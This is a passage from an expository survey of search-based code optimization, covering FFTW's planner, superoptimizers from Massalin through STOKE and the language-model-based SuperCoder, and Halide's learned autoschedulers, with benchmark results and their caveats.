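Frigo and Johnson's *The Design and Implementation of FFTW3* (2005) describes a rewritten planner with many more options. For example, it can change the order of loops or copy scattered data into neighboring locations before transforming it. The older planner could not represent these options because it treated each step as a single transform. The new one represents a problem as nested loops of transforms. Like ATLAS, which tried only a limited range of block sizes, the older planner could miss faster code outside its search space.

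Some of the new planner's choices surprised its designers. They hadn't expected it to copy the data first in large transforms that write their results to a separate array, but this often increased the speed by 20% or more. They had also assumed that one kind of loop should always move to the innermost level of the calculation, and an early version enforced this. When they removed the restriction, the planner often moved the loop only one or two levels down. Frigo and Johnson wrote that they could usually invent an explanation afterwards, but that they didn't really understand the choices because they couldn't predict them.

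SPIRAL, another system for generating Fourier transforms and related routines, rewrites a transform into mathematically equivalent formulas and searches for one that leads to fast code on a particular machine. It searches when it generates the code, whereas FFTW searches when the user's program runs. SPIRAL's developers also experimented with more search methods, including machine learning. According to Frigo and Johnson, the codelets from genfft were no slower than SPIRAL's, even though genfft produces the same C code for every machine. If so, a good theoretical ordering worked as well as searching for fast code in these small routines. The comparison doesn't cover large transforms, for which FFTW itself relies on search.

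### Planning time and saved plans

Timing many plans can take much longer than computing one transform, so FFTW lets the user decide how thoroughly to search. In measure mode, the planner times alternatives and keeps the fastest. In estimate mode, it picks the plan with the lowest total of arithmetic operations and extra loads and stores, without timing any. This can make planning several orders of magnitude faster.

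Yotov and colleagues had left open whether a formula could replace FFTW's search, as it nearly could for ATLAS. FFTW's estimate mode uses one simple formula. On a 2 GHz PowerPC G5, Frigo and Johnson found that it reduced the speed of one-dimensional transforms by a median of 20%, and by 72% in the worst case, compared with the most thorough search they tested. A better formula might reduce speed less, but Johnson and Frigo considered finding one an open research problem in 2008. One difficulty is that neighboring sizes can have completely different factors, so a good plan for one size may not help with the next.

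A shortened search came much closer. It typically took a tenth of the planning time and reduced the speed of the same one-dimensional transforms by at most 11%. For a two-dimensional transform of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers, however, it reduced the speed by 47%, because it left out a loop ordering that mattered there.

FFTW can also save its plans to disk as "wisdom", so that a program need not search again each time it starts. According to FFTW's manual, estimate mode will use any saved plan for the problem, but a request for a more thorough search reuses a saved plan only if it came from a search at least that thorough.

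Saved plans don't transfer well between processors. Frigo and Johnson swapped plans between a Pentium IV and a G5. On each machine, the other's plans were at least 20% slower than its own for a third or more of the sizes tested. The largest losses were 40% on the G5 and 34% on the Pentium IV.

### FFTW against other libraries

In the 1997 tests on a 167 MHz UltraSPARC, Sun's library was faster than FFTW for double-precision transforms of sizes 128 to 2,048 but slower for large ones. In single precision, FFTW was faster at every size tested. The 1998 comparison covered more than 40 other programs on seven machines. On an IBM RS/6000, FFTW was 55% faster than IBM's library at size 64, 12% slower at size 16,384, and 7% faster at size 131,072.

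The smaller differences may not mean much. Frigo and Johnson reported that repeated runs usually differed by up to 5%, and that shifting the data slightly in memory could change a result by 10%. On one Pentium Pro, adding a single line to FFTW slowed an unrelated FFT program by a factor of almost 20, and they didn't publish any results from that machine.

By 2005 they had tested FFTW against more than 50 other implementations on most modern general-purpose processors. They found it generally faster than the other publicly available programs and comparable to the vendors' libraries. On the Pentium IV, it had an advantage for sizes that aren't powers of two, because none of the other libraries they tested used vector instructions for those sizes. Adding vector instructions to FFTW had mostly meant changing genfft, which then produced new codelets for every size. The tests used a thorough timed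 search, called patient mode, and excluded planning time, so the results apply to programs that reuse a plan many times.

The results are too old to show how FFTW compares with vendor libraries today. In a 2008 book chapter, which reappeared online in February 2026, Johnson and Frigo still called FFTW competitive with those libraries. The chapter describes vector instructions that handle two double-precision numbers at a time, whereas the server processor in Schardl's matrix tests handles eight.

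## Superoptimizers: from exhaustive search to STOKE's random search

ATLAS and FFTW rearrange calculations that their developers already understood. A superoptimizer works on machine instructions and needs only the original code, not knowledge of the code's purpose.

### Massalin's exhaustive search

Massalin's *Superoptimizer* (1987) described a program for the Motorola 68020 processor that tried every instruction on a chosen list, then every pair, then every sequence of three, and so on. It stopped at the first sequence that behaved like the original code, so that sequence was the shortest possible with those instructions.

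One of Massalin's examples was the sign function, which returns 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative number and 0 for zero. Sun's C compiler translated it into nine instructions. Massalin expected most programmers to write it in eight, using comparisons and conditional jumps, and clever ones to write it in six. The superoptimizer found a version with four instructions and no jumps.

This version depends on the carry flag, a bit that records whether an addition or subtraction produced a carry or borrow beyond the register's highest bit. In the table, x is the input and r is a second register.

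| Instruction | x negative | x zero | x positive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Add x to itself | carry = 1 | carry = 0 | carry = 0 |
| 2. Subtract r and the carry from r | r = −1 | r = 0 | r = 0 |
| 3. Subtract the doubled x and the carry from zero | carry = 1 | carry = 0 | carry = 1 |
| 4. Add r and the carry to r | r = −1 | r = 0 | r = 1 |

Doubling x pushes its sign bit into the carry flag. The second instruction subtracts r from itself and leaves only the carry, so the old contents of r don't matter. After the third instruction, the carry flag shows whether x was nonzero.

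Massalin's first version compared logical formulas for the original program and each candidate. It could test about 40 candidates per second, enough for sequences of up to three instructions. A later version ran each candidate on a few hand-picked inputs instead. For the sign function, the first three were −1000, 0 and 456, which eliminate any program that always returns the same answer. This version tested 50,000 candidates per second and found programs of 12 instructions in several hours. Massalin checked the results by hand and had yet to find a wrong one.

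To search sequences that long, Massalin had to restrict the list to 10 to 15 types of instruction, as Schkufza and colleagues point out. Each extra position multiplies the number of sequences by the number of instructions available. Bansal and Aiken, in *Automatic Generation of Peephole Superoptimizers* (2006), counted 5,453 instructions for Intel's x86 processors, even after limiting which registers and constants could appear. That gives nearly 30 million pairs and 162 billion sequences of three. Their program tried about 500,000 sequences per second, so it would have needed almost four days to try every sequence of three and 56 years to try every sequence of four. Aha!, a later exhaustive search program, can handle sequences of only four instructions on most machines, according to *A Hacker's Assistant* (2008).

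### Bansal and Aiken's table of replacements

Many compilers include a peephole optimizer, which looks at a few neighboring instructions at a time and replaces known wasteful sequences with better ones. Experts had written these rules by hand, typically a few hundred per compiler. Bansal and Aiken used a superoptimizer to find the rules in advance, so that a compiler would only have to look them up.

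They first harvested short instruction sequences from compiled programs. They ran each sequence from two random machine states and condensed the results into a number called a fingerprint. Their program then enumerated sequences of up to three instructions and looked for harvested sequences with the same fingerprint. When it found a match, it ran more tests and used a logic solver to check that the two sequences were equivalent. If the new sequence was also faster, the pair became a rule. One enumeration could therefore improve thousands of sequences, whereas Massalin's program worked on one function at a time.

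Bansal and Aiken also avoided testing the same program under different register names. On a machine with eight registers, an instruction that copies one register to another has 56 versions, and a rule for one works for all. By leaving out such duplicates and instructions with more efficient equivalents, they reduced the 162 billion three-instruction sequences to 3.1 billion, which would take less than two hours at the same rate.

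Unlike Massalin, they found several pairs of programs that passed the tests but were not equivalent. Some pairs gave different results only when two memory addresses were the same, which almost never occurs in random tests.

On six small array-processing kernels, the new code ran 1.7 to 10 times as fast as the output of gcc, the GNU C compiler. Some of the largest gains came from vector instructions, which gcc did not appear to use at the time. Complete programs from a standard benchmark gained only 1 to 5%, and less than 1% when the original code came from Intel's compiler. The rules carried over to new programs. After training only on the benchmark programs, the optimizer found 97% of the improvements it could make to the Firefox browser.

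### STOKE's cost function

A compiler can apply short replacements one after another, but no series of them leads to some of the fastest programs. Schkufza and colleagues, who included Aiken, found an example in the encryption library OpenSSL. To reach such programs, they gave up trying every possibility. Their superoptimizer, STOKE, makes random changes to sequences of up to 50 instructions, using a large part of the nearly 400 operations available on 64-bit x86 processors. It tries to lower

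cost = errors + estimated running time

STOKE measures a candidate's errors by running it on 32 test inputs and counting the output bits that differ from the correct ones. It adds penalties for faults such as reading from forbidden memory addresses. A theorem prover could check far fewer than 100 candidates per second, while STOKE could run almost 500,000 tests per second. By 2016 an improved version could run one to ten million tests per second, according to the blog post *Stochastic program optimization*.

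Counting bits also guides the search. A program with three wrong bits gets a better score than one with 30, whereas a proof would show only that both are wrong. Schkufza and colleagues made the count more useful by giving credit for correct values in the wrong place. Suppose the answer should be 1111 in register A, and a candidate leaves 0000 there but 1111 in register D. Checking only register A would give the candidate the worst possible score, even though it calculated the answer correctly. STOKE checks the other registers too and adds a small penalty for the wrong location. In the time this new count took to find a correct program for the OpenSSL example, the stricter count did little better than purely random search.

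STOKE estimates a program's running time by adding up the average durations of its instructions. At the end of the search, it times every candidate whose cost is within 20% of the lowest.

### Random edits and the acceptance rule

An instruction has an opcode, which specifies the operation, and operands, which are the registers, memory locations or constants that it works on. At each step, STOKE makes one of four random edits:

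- It replaces an opcode with another that takes the same kinds of operands.
- It replaces one operand.
- It swaps two instructions.
- It replaces a whole instruction with a random one or an empty slot, or fills an empty slot.

About half the edits change an operand, and the other three types are about equally common. STOKE then calculates the new program's cost and accepts the edit with probability

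min(1, exp(−b × change in cost))

where b is a constant that sets how strict the search is. If the cost falls or stays the same, the exponential is at least 1, so STOKE always accepts the edit. With b = 1, an edit that raises the cost by 2 has a probability of exp(−2) ≈ 0.135, so STOKE accepts it about 13.5% of the time. An increase of 5 has a probability of only 0.7%. Schkufza and colleagues used b = 0.1, which is much more tolerant: STOKE accepts an increase of 2 about 82% of the time and an increase of 20 about 13.5% of the time.

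The rule comes from Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard sampling method. If the search ran forever, it would visit each program with a frequency proportional to exp(−b × cost), so it would visit the lowest-cost programs most often. The rule uses the difference between two programs' costs because the ratio of their frequencies depends only on that difference. (Schkufza and colleagues print a ratio of costs in one equation but use the difference in a later one.) This simple form of the rule requires every edit to be as likely as the edit that undoes it, and STOKE's four types of edit satisfy this.

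Accepting worse programs helps because many improvements take more than one edit. Suppose one instruction writes a value to register 1 and the next reads it from there. To free register 1, STOKE has to change both instructions to use register 2, but it edits only one at a time. After the first edit, the second instruction reads the wrong value, so STOKE scores the program as worse. Hill climbing would reject that edit and never reach the second one. STOKE sometimes accepts it, and the program becomes correct again if the matching edit follows.

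STOKE also uses the rule to save time. It draws its random number before running the tests, so it can work out the highest cost it would accept. If the current cost is 100, b is 0.1 and the random number is 0.5, the limit is about 107. STOKE stops testing as soon as the candidate's cost exceeds the limit. On the OpenSSL example, this almost tripled the number of candidates it could try per second.

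### Separate phases for correctness and speed

An early version of STOKE could turn unoptimized code into the equivalent of gcc's best output, but it rarely matched code written by experts, which may use a completely different algorithm. To reach that algorithm through small edits, the search would have to build it beside the old one, with the program's score getting worse throughout, and delete the old one only at the end. The acceptance rule allows this, but the chance of it happening in a reasonable time is negligible.

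Schkufza and colleagues therefore divided the search into two phases. The synthesis phase starts from random instructions and searches for any correct program, regardless of speed. The optimization phase starts from the original program and any that synthesis found, and searches for faster versions. Each phase ran for up to 30 minutes on a cluster of 40 dual-core machines.

Despite the huge number of possible 50-instruction sequences, synthesis works when the search can find a correct program in pieces, each of which gets more of the output bits right. It works poorly for a long calculation that ends in a single yes or no, because a half-finished version may score no better than a guess.

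### Proving that two programs are equivalent

Once a candidate has passed all the tests, STOKE gives a theorem prover formulas describing how each instruction in the original program and the candidate changes the registers and memory. Any input on which the programs differ becomes a new test. The prover could not handle more than one 64-bit multiplication or division in a program, and some of the benchmark programs had four. STOKE therefore treats these operations as black boxes that return the same result for the same inputs. This does not let wrong programs through, but it could make the prover reject a correct program that computes the same product another way.

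The proof covers only correctness. A random search cannot establish that STOKE's version of the OpenSSL kernel is the fastest possible on 64-bit x86 processors, though Schkufza and colleagues believed it was.

### STOKE against compilers and handwritten code

The OpenSSL example was a Montgomery multiplication kernel, part of the library's arithmetic on very large numbers. Schkufza and colleagues started from 116 lines of unoptimized code. With full optimization (-O3), gcc split a 128-bit multiplication into four 64-bit multiplications and combined the results. STOKE found a single instruction that does the whole multiplication, and moved the inputs into the registers it requires. Its 11-instruction program ran 1.6 times as fast as gcc's and slightly faster than the assembly code that experts had written for OpenSSL.

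They also tested STOKE on 25 small programs from *Hacker's Delight*, a book of tricks for manipulating bits. It generally matched the output of gcc and Intel's compiler at full optimization, and for five of the programs it found a different algorithm. One of these, p21, cycles through three values, from a to b, b to c and c back to a. The book's version avoids jumps and conditional moves, because some processors lack conditional moves. The x86 has them, but gcc translated the book's formula literally into 15 instructions. STOKE replaced these with five, including two conditional moves.

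Another test was SAXPY, a BLAS routine that multiplies one vector by a number and adds another vector. Unlike gcc, STOKE used vector instructions for it. But a reader of the blog post noticed that the published code multiplies and adds 16-bit numbers, although the inputs are 32-bit. As printed, it would compute 300 × 300 as 24,464 instead of 90,000. Random 32-bit test inputs should have exposed this error immediately, so it may be a printing mistake.

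In *Evaluating STOKE*, a student project at Delft University of Technology, Kowalewski repeated four of the experiments on a laptop. STOKE's version of p21 took 51% less time than gcc -O3's, and its version of another *Hacker's Delight* program took 10 to 14% less. For SAXPY the difference was almost zero, although STOKE's version had far fewer instructions. Kowalewski puts the original gain at about 30%. The fourth program, which traverses a linked list, was also no faster. On a new program with branches that could never run, STOKE's code was about 14% slower than gcc's.

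STOKE's developers later adapted it to floating-point arithmetic, which rounds its results anyway. They let the outputs differ from the original program's by a limited amount, so the search could trade precision for speed. Some routines ran up to six times as fast as the handwritten originals in an Intel numerical library, and complete applications that could tolerate the loss of precision ran more than 30% faster. These gains are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the faster routines are less precise. Provers could not verify most of these routines, so the developers ran a separate search for the largest error.

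### Loops and misleading near misses

The 2012 version of STOKE could only search code without loops, so in a program with a loop, it improved the straight-line code inside. In a program that doubles every number in a linked list, STOKE replaced the multiplication with a faster bit shift, but still copied the current position to and from memory on every pass. The version from gcc was faster because it kept the position in a register, which requires analyzing more than a single pass. Bansal and Aiken's optimizer missed the same improvement.

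Later versions accept loops. In the tutorial in the README file of *STOKE*, a loop that counts the ones in a binary number by checking one bit at a time becomes a single x86 instruction, which cuts the time for 100 million calls from 1.05 to 0.13 seconds. According to the README, the test inputs must include numbers longer than 32 bits, because otherwise STOKE sometimes chooses an instruction that counts only the lower half of the register. STOKE can check loops for a limited number of passes or try to prove them correct for every input, but the README describes the program that attempts the proofs as not very robust.

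Kowalewski had little success with loops. STOKE's version of a program for the traveling salesman problem crashed, and about 24 hours of searching produced nothing for two other demanding programs.

Synthesis also failed on three of the *Hacker's Delight* programs, because a simple wrong program gave almost the right output. One of the three rounds a number up to the next power of two. A power of two has only one bit set to 1, so a program that always returns zero gets just one bit wrong per test. It scores very well but contains nothing that helps the search find the correct program. The optimization phase still made the originals about as fast as the compilers' versions.

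STOKE's developers write that it "isn't production ready" and that nobody is actively working on it. They don't expect it to improve on gcc or LLVM, another widely used compiler, for an arbitrary loop. But STOKE became a model for later work and served as a baseline for AlphaDev.

### How compilers use the results

Superoptimizers have influenced compilers more as a source of rules than as tools programmers run themselves. The GNU project adopted the idea early. In *Eliminating Branches using a Superoptimizer and the GNU C Compiler*, Granlund and Kenner (1992) combined an exhaustive search with gcc to find code without jumps.

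Souper similarly searches the intermediate code that LLVM produces between the source code and the machine instructions, and reports more efficient replacements that the compiler has missed. LLVM's developers have turned some of these into compiler rules by hand, so users get the faster code without running a search. A developer can also rewrite a narrow finding to cover many similar cases. A superoptimizer for WebAssembly, the portable code that web browsers run, also builds on Souper.

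Bansal and Aiken, in *Binary Translation Using Peephole Superoptimizers*, used learned replacements to translate PowerPC programs to x86. The translated code was at least comparable to that of existing translators, which had taken much more engineering work. The software company Embecosm reviewed the commercial prospects of superoptimization and concluded that superoptimizing all code is infeasible, but that the method is practical for heavily used routines and for finding replacement rules for a particular processor. Other researchers have adapted superoptimization to the graphs of operations that make up neural networks.

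### Language models as superoptimizers

*SuperCoder* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), which Aiken also worked on, replaced the random edits with a language model. The model receives a C program and the assembly that gcc -O3 produced from it, and writes a new assembly version. The researchers collected 8,072 programs from programming competitions, averaging 130 lines of assembly, and set aside 200 for the final evaluation. Programs in earlier superoptimizer benchmarks had at most 15 lines and no loops.

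They started with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a fairly small model for writing code, and trained it by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs with a high reward more likely. The reward was the program's speedup over gcc if it passed every test, and zero otherwise. Unlike STOKE's cost function, this reward gives no credit to programs that are almost right. The model could probably learn without such credit because it already produced many correct programs before training.

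| Model | Programs passing all tests | Average speedup over gcc -O3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, before training | 61.4% | 1.10 |
| Claude Opus 4, best of the existing models tested | 51.5% | 1.43 |
| SuperCoder | 95.0% | 1.46 |

When a new version was wrong or slower, Wei and colleagues kept gcc's code and counted the speedup as 1. Claude Opus 4 therefore came close to SuperCoder's average even though almost half of the programs it wrote failed. The 23 existing models were current in 2025, and newer ones may do better.

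SuperCoder can work on longer programs than STOKE partly because Wei and colleagues did not require a proof of correctness. Their tests covered, on average, 96.2% of a program's lines and 87.3% of its branches. The 95% figure is therefore an upper limit on the share of programs that are correct for every input. Bansal and Aiken had earlier found incorrect sequences of only a few instructions that passed their tests.

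SuperCoder is also less specialized than STOKE, though both do the same job. It started as a model that could write many kinds of programs from written requests, while STOKE can only rearrange and replace x86 instructions.

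## Halide's autoschedulers: learning to predict which version is fast

STOKE and SuperCoder have to discard many incorrect programs. Halide, a programming language for image processing, avoids most of this work by splitting every program into an algorithm and a schedule. The algorithm defines the value of each pixel. The schedule sets when the program computes each value, where it stores the result, and how it divides the work among cores and vector instructions. A search that changes only the schedule can make the program slower, but it can't make the program's output incorrect.

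Adams (2025), in *Decoupling Performance and Correctness with User-Schedulable Languages*, calls this Halide's core guarantee. The guarantee also means no schedule can crash the program or make it read outside an array. A programmer can try many schedules without debugging each one, whereas someone writing C by hand has time for only a few. According to the survey *Scheduling Languages* (2024), Halide popularized pairing a simple specification with a separate recipe for making it fast. Later languages adopted the split, including TVM, a compiler for neural networks.

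### Five schedules for one blur

Ragan-Kelley, Barnes and colleagues (2013), in *Halide*, explain schedules with a blur that adds up the 3 × 3 square of pixels around each point. The algorithm has two stages, a horizontal sum and then a vertical one. If p is the input image, h the horizontal sums and v the result, the stages are:

h(x, y) = p(x−1, y) + p(x, y) + p(x+1, y)

v(x, y) = h(x, y−1) + h(x, y) + h(x, y+1)

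Each horizontal sum contributes to three output pixels, one above the other. The program can compute and store all the horizontal sums before it starts the second stage. For an image of 3,072 by 2,048 pixels, it writes about 6.3 million sums to memory and reads them back after they have left the cache. Or it can fuse the stages by computing the horizontal sums inside the loop that uses them. Full fusion stores almost nothing, but it computes every horizontal sum three times. This doubles the total arithmetic, because the program still computes each vertical sum only once.

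A third schedule keeps only the last three rows of horizontal sums. It repeats no work, but it has to process the rows in order, so different cores can't work on different parts of the image.

Tiling is a compromise in which the program cuts the image into tiles of 32 × 32 pixels and finishes both stages on one tile before starting the next. Each tile needs 34 rows of horizontal sums, because the vertical sums reach one row beyond the tile at the top and bottom. The program computes these extra rows twice, once for each neighboring tile, which adds about 6% to the work of the first stage. The last schedule in the table cuts the image into strips of eight rows and keeps three rows of sums within each strip.

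| Schedule | Horizontal sums computed per pixel | Most operations between computing a sum and reusing it | Pixels the program can work on at once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Store the whole first stage | 1 | 18.9 million | 6.3 million |
| Fuse the stages fully | 3 | 9 | 6.3 million |
| Keep the last three rows | 1 | 18,432 | 3,072 |
| Tiles of 32 × 32 | 1.06 | 3,264 | 6.3 million |
| Strips of eight rows, keeping three | 1.25 | 18,432 | 786,432 |

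The tiled version ran ten times as fast as the one that stored the whole first stage, with the same number of threads and the same vector instructions. The strip version was 10% faster than the tiled version on one machine and 10% slower on another.

Real programs have many more stages. The local Laplacian filter, which adjusts local contrast, has 99, and the best choice for one stage depends on the choices for the others. Ragan-Kelley and colleagues estimate that this filter has at least 10^720 possible schedules. A library of fast routines can't make these choices, because much of the gain comes from combining work across stages.

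### The genetic search of 2013

The first automatic scheduler used a genetic algorithm. It compiled and timed a population of 128 schedules. To make the next generation, it copied the fastest, combined parts of two good schedules, made random changes to others, and added some new random ones. Some of the changes drew on the developers' knowledge of image processing, such as fusing a chain of stages or inserting one of three common patterns from a text file.

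The search still had to reject schedules that made no sense, such as one that placed a stage inside a nonexistent loop. It also compared each program's output with that of a correct version, but only as a precaution.

Ragan-Kelley and colleagues compared the results with the best expert implementations they could find, on a four-core Intel processor.

| Program | Stages | Halide with search (ms) | Expert code (ms) |
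| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blur | 2 | 11 | 13 |
| Bilateral grid (smooths an image but keeps its edges) | 7 | 36 | 158 |
| Camera pipeline (turns raw sensor data into a picture) | 32 | 14 | 49 |
| Multi-scale interpolation (blends images together) | 49 | 32 | 54 |
| Local Laplacian filter | 99 | 113 | 189 |

Adobe's programmers spent several months on their version of the local Laplacian filter, including two to three weeks making it faster. The Halide version took one day to write, plus the time for the search. The largest gain, for the bilateral grid, came partly from using several cores, since the expert version used only one. The expert versions were all ordinary code rather than Halide programs, so the table measures the combined effect of the language and the search. It doesn't show whether the search would have beaten an expert writing Halide schedules.

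Each search took between two hours and two days. The resulting schedules could also depend heavily on image size. On a 0.3-megapixel image, a blur schedule tuned for 30-megapixel images took 1.1 milliseconds, while one tuned at the smaller size took 0.07 milliseconds. Schedules tuned on small images lost much less speed on large ones, about 20% for the blur and nothing measurable for two other programs.

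### The 2016 heuristic and the system of 2019

In 2016 Mullapudi and colleagues replaced the genetic search with a method that became Halide's standard autoscheduler. It is much faster because it doesn't time any code. It fits the program to a simple template and uses a handwritten cost model to choose which stages to fuse and how large to make the tiles. The search is greedy, taking whatever looks best at each step and never going back. The template allows only one level of tiling and fusion, and it rules out schedules that keep a few rows and reuse them, like the strips in the blur example.

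Adams, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Optimize Halide with Tree Search and Random Programs*, presented a system with a much larger search space and a cost model trained on timings. The system starts with the last stage of a program and works back to the input. For each stage, it first decides where to compute and store the stage relative to the later stages that use it, which can add another level of tiling to those later stages. It then chooses tile sizes for the stage itself, so that different threads can work on different tiles and vector instructions can handle several pixels at once.

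A program with 99 stages therefore needs 198 decisions. The system makes them using beam search, which keeps a fixed number of partial schedules. Suppose it keeps 32 and each has 100 possible continuations. At each decision, it predicts the running time of all 3,200 and keeps the fastest 32. One pass through the program then requires about 634,000 predictions, whereas trying every combination would require 100^198. If the beam holds only one schedule, the search is greedy.

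There are so many possible tile sizes that the beam can fill up with 32 minor variations on one schedule. To prevent this, the system penalizes a candidate whose overall loop structure matches that of a better one. It makes five passes, settling the broad structure first and the details later. Without this scheme, even a beam of 160 did no better than greedy search.

Adams and colleagues also excluded options that were unlikely to be fast. For example, a schedule could not compute the same value more than ten times, except in stages that only copy data.

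### How the cost model predicts running time

Compiling and timing one schedule takes several seconds, far too long for a search that considers hundreds of thousands. The system instead calculates 39 numbers for each stage of a schedule, such as how many values the stage computes and how many bytes it reads. Handwritten formulas combine these into 27 terms that should each grow in proportion to running time. A small neural network then supplies a weight for each term:

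predicted time for a stage = w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + … + w₂₇t₂₇

One term is the number of times the stage reserves memory, and its weight is the predicted time each reservation takes. Other terms estimate how much data one core must fetch from another, or the delays when a program first uses new memory. The network calculates the weights from the schedule and the kinds of operation in the stage. Adams and colleagues chose this design because running times vary so widely that predicting them directly would take a large network, which would be hard to train.

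Training requires many programs, but few real Halide programs were available, so Adams and colleagues wrote a generator that strings together randomly chosen stages of kinds common in image processing and neural networks, such as blurs, changes of resolution and convolutions. The programs didn't have to do anything useful, because the model evaluates each stage using only its immediate context.

The search needed a cost model to produce schedules for these programs, but none had been trained yet, so the first round used a model with random weights. Its schedules nearly always led to code that ran. Adams and colleagues timed that code, trained the model on the results, and used it to generate schedules for the next round. Each round covered 320,000 schedules, 32 for each of 10,000 random programs, and five rounds were enough. Training concentrated on telling fast schedules apart, because predicting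 exactly how slow a bad schedule is doesn't help the search.

Once trained, the model could assess 1.47 million schedules for one program in 166 seconds, or almost 9,000 per second. Users with more time can have the system compile and time a sample of promising schedules and retrain the model on those timings as it goes.

### Results, and who the experts were

Adams and colleagues tested the system on 16 programs, using a desktop Intel processor and a five-megapixel image for most of them. These included the camera pipeline, the local Laplacian filter, several other filters, matrix multiplication, one layer of a neural network, and the complete image-recognition network ResNet-50.

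| Method | Search time | Average speed (2016 autoscheduler = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy search | Up to 1.6 seconds | 1.50 |
| Human experts | Not reported | 1.70 |
| Beam search | Up to 166 seconds | 1.75 |
| Timing 32 candidates | About ten minutes | 1.95 |
| Timing and retraining | About three hours | 2.35 |

The paper's abstract rounds the beam-search result to "almost twice as fast". It also describes the scheduler as the first automatic one to beat human experts significantly on average. That claim depends on timing candidate schedules, since beam search alone was only slightly ahead of the experts.

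The comparison also depends on which experts wrote the schedules. Most of the programs and their schedules came from Halide's public code or from the 2016 work, so they weren't written for a contest. Adams and colleagues wrote the schedule for the neural-network layer themselves, and ResNet-50 had no human schedule at all. One schedule, by a co-creator of Halide, did especially badly. Without it, the experts' average rises from 1.70 to 2.10, and only the three-hour search still beats that average. Adams and colleagues write that the experts worked on a similar time scale, "hours", but don't report how long any of them took.

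When Adams and colleagues limited the new search to the schedules the 2016 autoscheduler could consider, it still produced code 28% faster than the older system's, compared with 75% faster in the full space. Both the larger space and the better search method therefore contributed. Most of the further gain from the three-hour search came from timing more candidates. Without timing, beam search with the retrained model reached 1.82, barely better than before.

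### A harder contest on graphics processors

Anderson, Adams and colleagues extended the method to graphics processors (GPUs) in *Efficient Automatic Scheduling of Imaging and Vision Pipelines for the GPU* (2021). A GPU runs thousands of threads in groups called blocks, and each level of grouping adds another set of tile sizes to choose from. Fourteen identical filters in a row can produce almost three million options, even if none are fused.

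The new version groups schedules with a similar structure and scores only a few from each group. It also decides quickly on the stages that take the least time to run, leaving more time for the slowest ones, and reuses earlier calculations when part of a schedule hasn't changed. Together these changes cut the average search from about 370 seconds to 7.6 seconds. The model can score tens of thousands of schedules per second.

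In tests of 17 programs on an NVIDIA V100, the schedules the model picked without any timing were on average 7% faster than those of the best earlier GPU autoscheduler for Halide, published in 2020. Timing the five schedules the model ranked highest raised the gain to 30%. Timing 1,600 schedules, which took 9 to 71 minutes per program, raised it to 66%.

This time the human experts could see the autoscheduler's best times, though not its schedules, and they kept improving their own schedules during the project. For one program, an expert continued for days after the automatic results were final. With full timing, the autoscheduler reached 95% of the experts' average speed, which implies only about 60% for the model alone. It still beat the experts on most programs, and its largest gains were on the most complicated ones.

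Anderson and colleagues mention that many of the experts' new schedules were substantially faster than the ones in Halide's public code, which earlier studies had used unchanged. The new schedules were for GPUs, so this doesn't directly undercut the 2019 comparison on ordinary processors, but it makes me doubt that the 2019 experts had written the fastest schedules they could.

Some of the human experts' advantage came from options outside the autoscheduler's search space. For several programs, the experts used instructions that let neighboring threads exchange data directly.

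### When the model's training data no longer fit

Yotov and colleagues replaced ATLAS's search with formulas, which required a detailed understanding of the code generator. A learned cost model requires less of that understanding because it learns its weights from measurements. People still have to decide what to measure, and Adams and colleagues say that designing new terms for slow schedules is difficult. The model is also less accurate when the user's programs differ from the ones it was trained on.

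On new random programs from the same generator, the predictions had an R² of 0.96 (1 would be perfect), and timing candidates gave no further benefit. Timing did help on real programs, so the model must have been missing some of the fastest schedules. The GPU model was trained on both random programs and the other test programs, but its predictions for a new program usually correlated only weakly with the actual times. The schedule it predicted would be fastest took on average 48% longer than the fastest in the batch, compared with 106% for an average schedule. Training on the program itself improved the predictions considerably.

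Holbrook (2021), in *ProgGen*, a master's thesis at MIT, tested the 2019 design on other kinds of programs. Holbrook trained the model ten times on random programs, because the results varied noticeably with the starting weights and the order of the training data. Compared with the 2016 autoscheduler, the average speeds were:

| Test programs | Speed (2016 autoscheduler = 1) |
| --- | --- |
| Most of the 2019 benchmarks | 1.46 |
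| Other image processing | 2.88 |
| Linear algebra | 4.26 |
| Video processing | 0.85 |

On video programs, the learned model produced slower code than the simple heuristic did. This may be because the random generator builds programs around individual color images, although the model doesn't always do badly on unfamiliar programs. The largest gain was in linear algebra, perhaps because fast matrix multiplication needs several levels of tiling and the older system allowed only one.

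Holbrook also found that a model's average percentage error, the usual measure of its accuracy, was a poor predictor of how fast the final schedules would be. A better predictor was whether the few schedules the model ranked highest were actually fast. During training, the errors kept falling on the randomly generated programs but not on the real test programs, possibly because the model had fitted the random ones too closely.

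Different hardware causes similar problems, though small differences matter little because the model only has to rank schedules correctly. Adams and colleagues trained their model on Intel server processors, and it also worked well on a desktop processor. On a small ARM processor, the schedules found by beam search were still 23% faster than the 2016 autoscheduler's, compared with 75% faster on Intel. Adapting the system properly to a new type of processor takes hundreds of thousands of new random programs and sometimes new terms in the model.

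Other errors come from shortcuts in the calculation. To save time, the system examines only the middle pass of each loop and treats the others as similar. When a program adds a matrix to its own transpose (the matrix with rows and columns swapped), the middle pass needs unusually little data, so the search could choose a very slow schedule. Accurate predictions also depend on what the compiler will do with the finished schedule. On GPUs, the compiler sometimes runs out of registers and moves values to slower memory. Anderson and colleagues found this so hard to predict that they compiled the candidates and discarded the affected ones.

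### Autoschedulers in production

Halide itself is widely used. A 2025 lecture for Stanford's parallel computing course, CS149, lists Instagram, Adobe and the camera software on Google's phones among its users. Adams worked on the Pixel camera at Google and has worked on Photoshop at Adobe since 2019.

It is much less clear how often these companies let an autoscheduler write the schedules for the products they ship, although the tools are available. The main part of the 2019 system is now in Halide's public code, according to the project page by Adams and colleagues. The chipmaker Qualcomm documents an autoscheduler for its processors' vector units, which also uses beam search and a partly learned cost model.

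Adams's 2025 slides suggest that people still write many schedules by hand. Adams describes a few performance engineers helping many algorithm engineers, and warns that languages like Halide make experts more productive without reducing the expertise required. The slides don't mention autoschedulers. Adams asks on the last slide whether an AI agent should write the schedule, but also lists as a drawback that language models are bad at writing code in these languages.

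## Compiler autotuning: choosing flags, passes and heuristics by search

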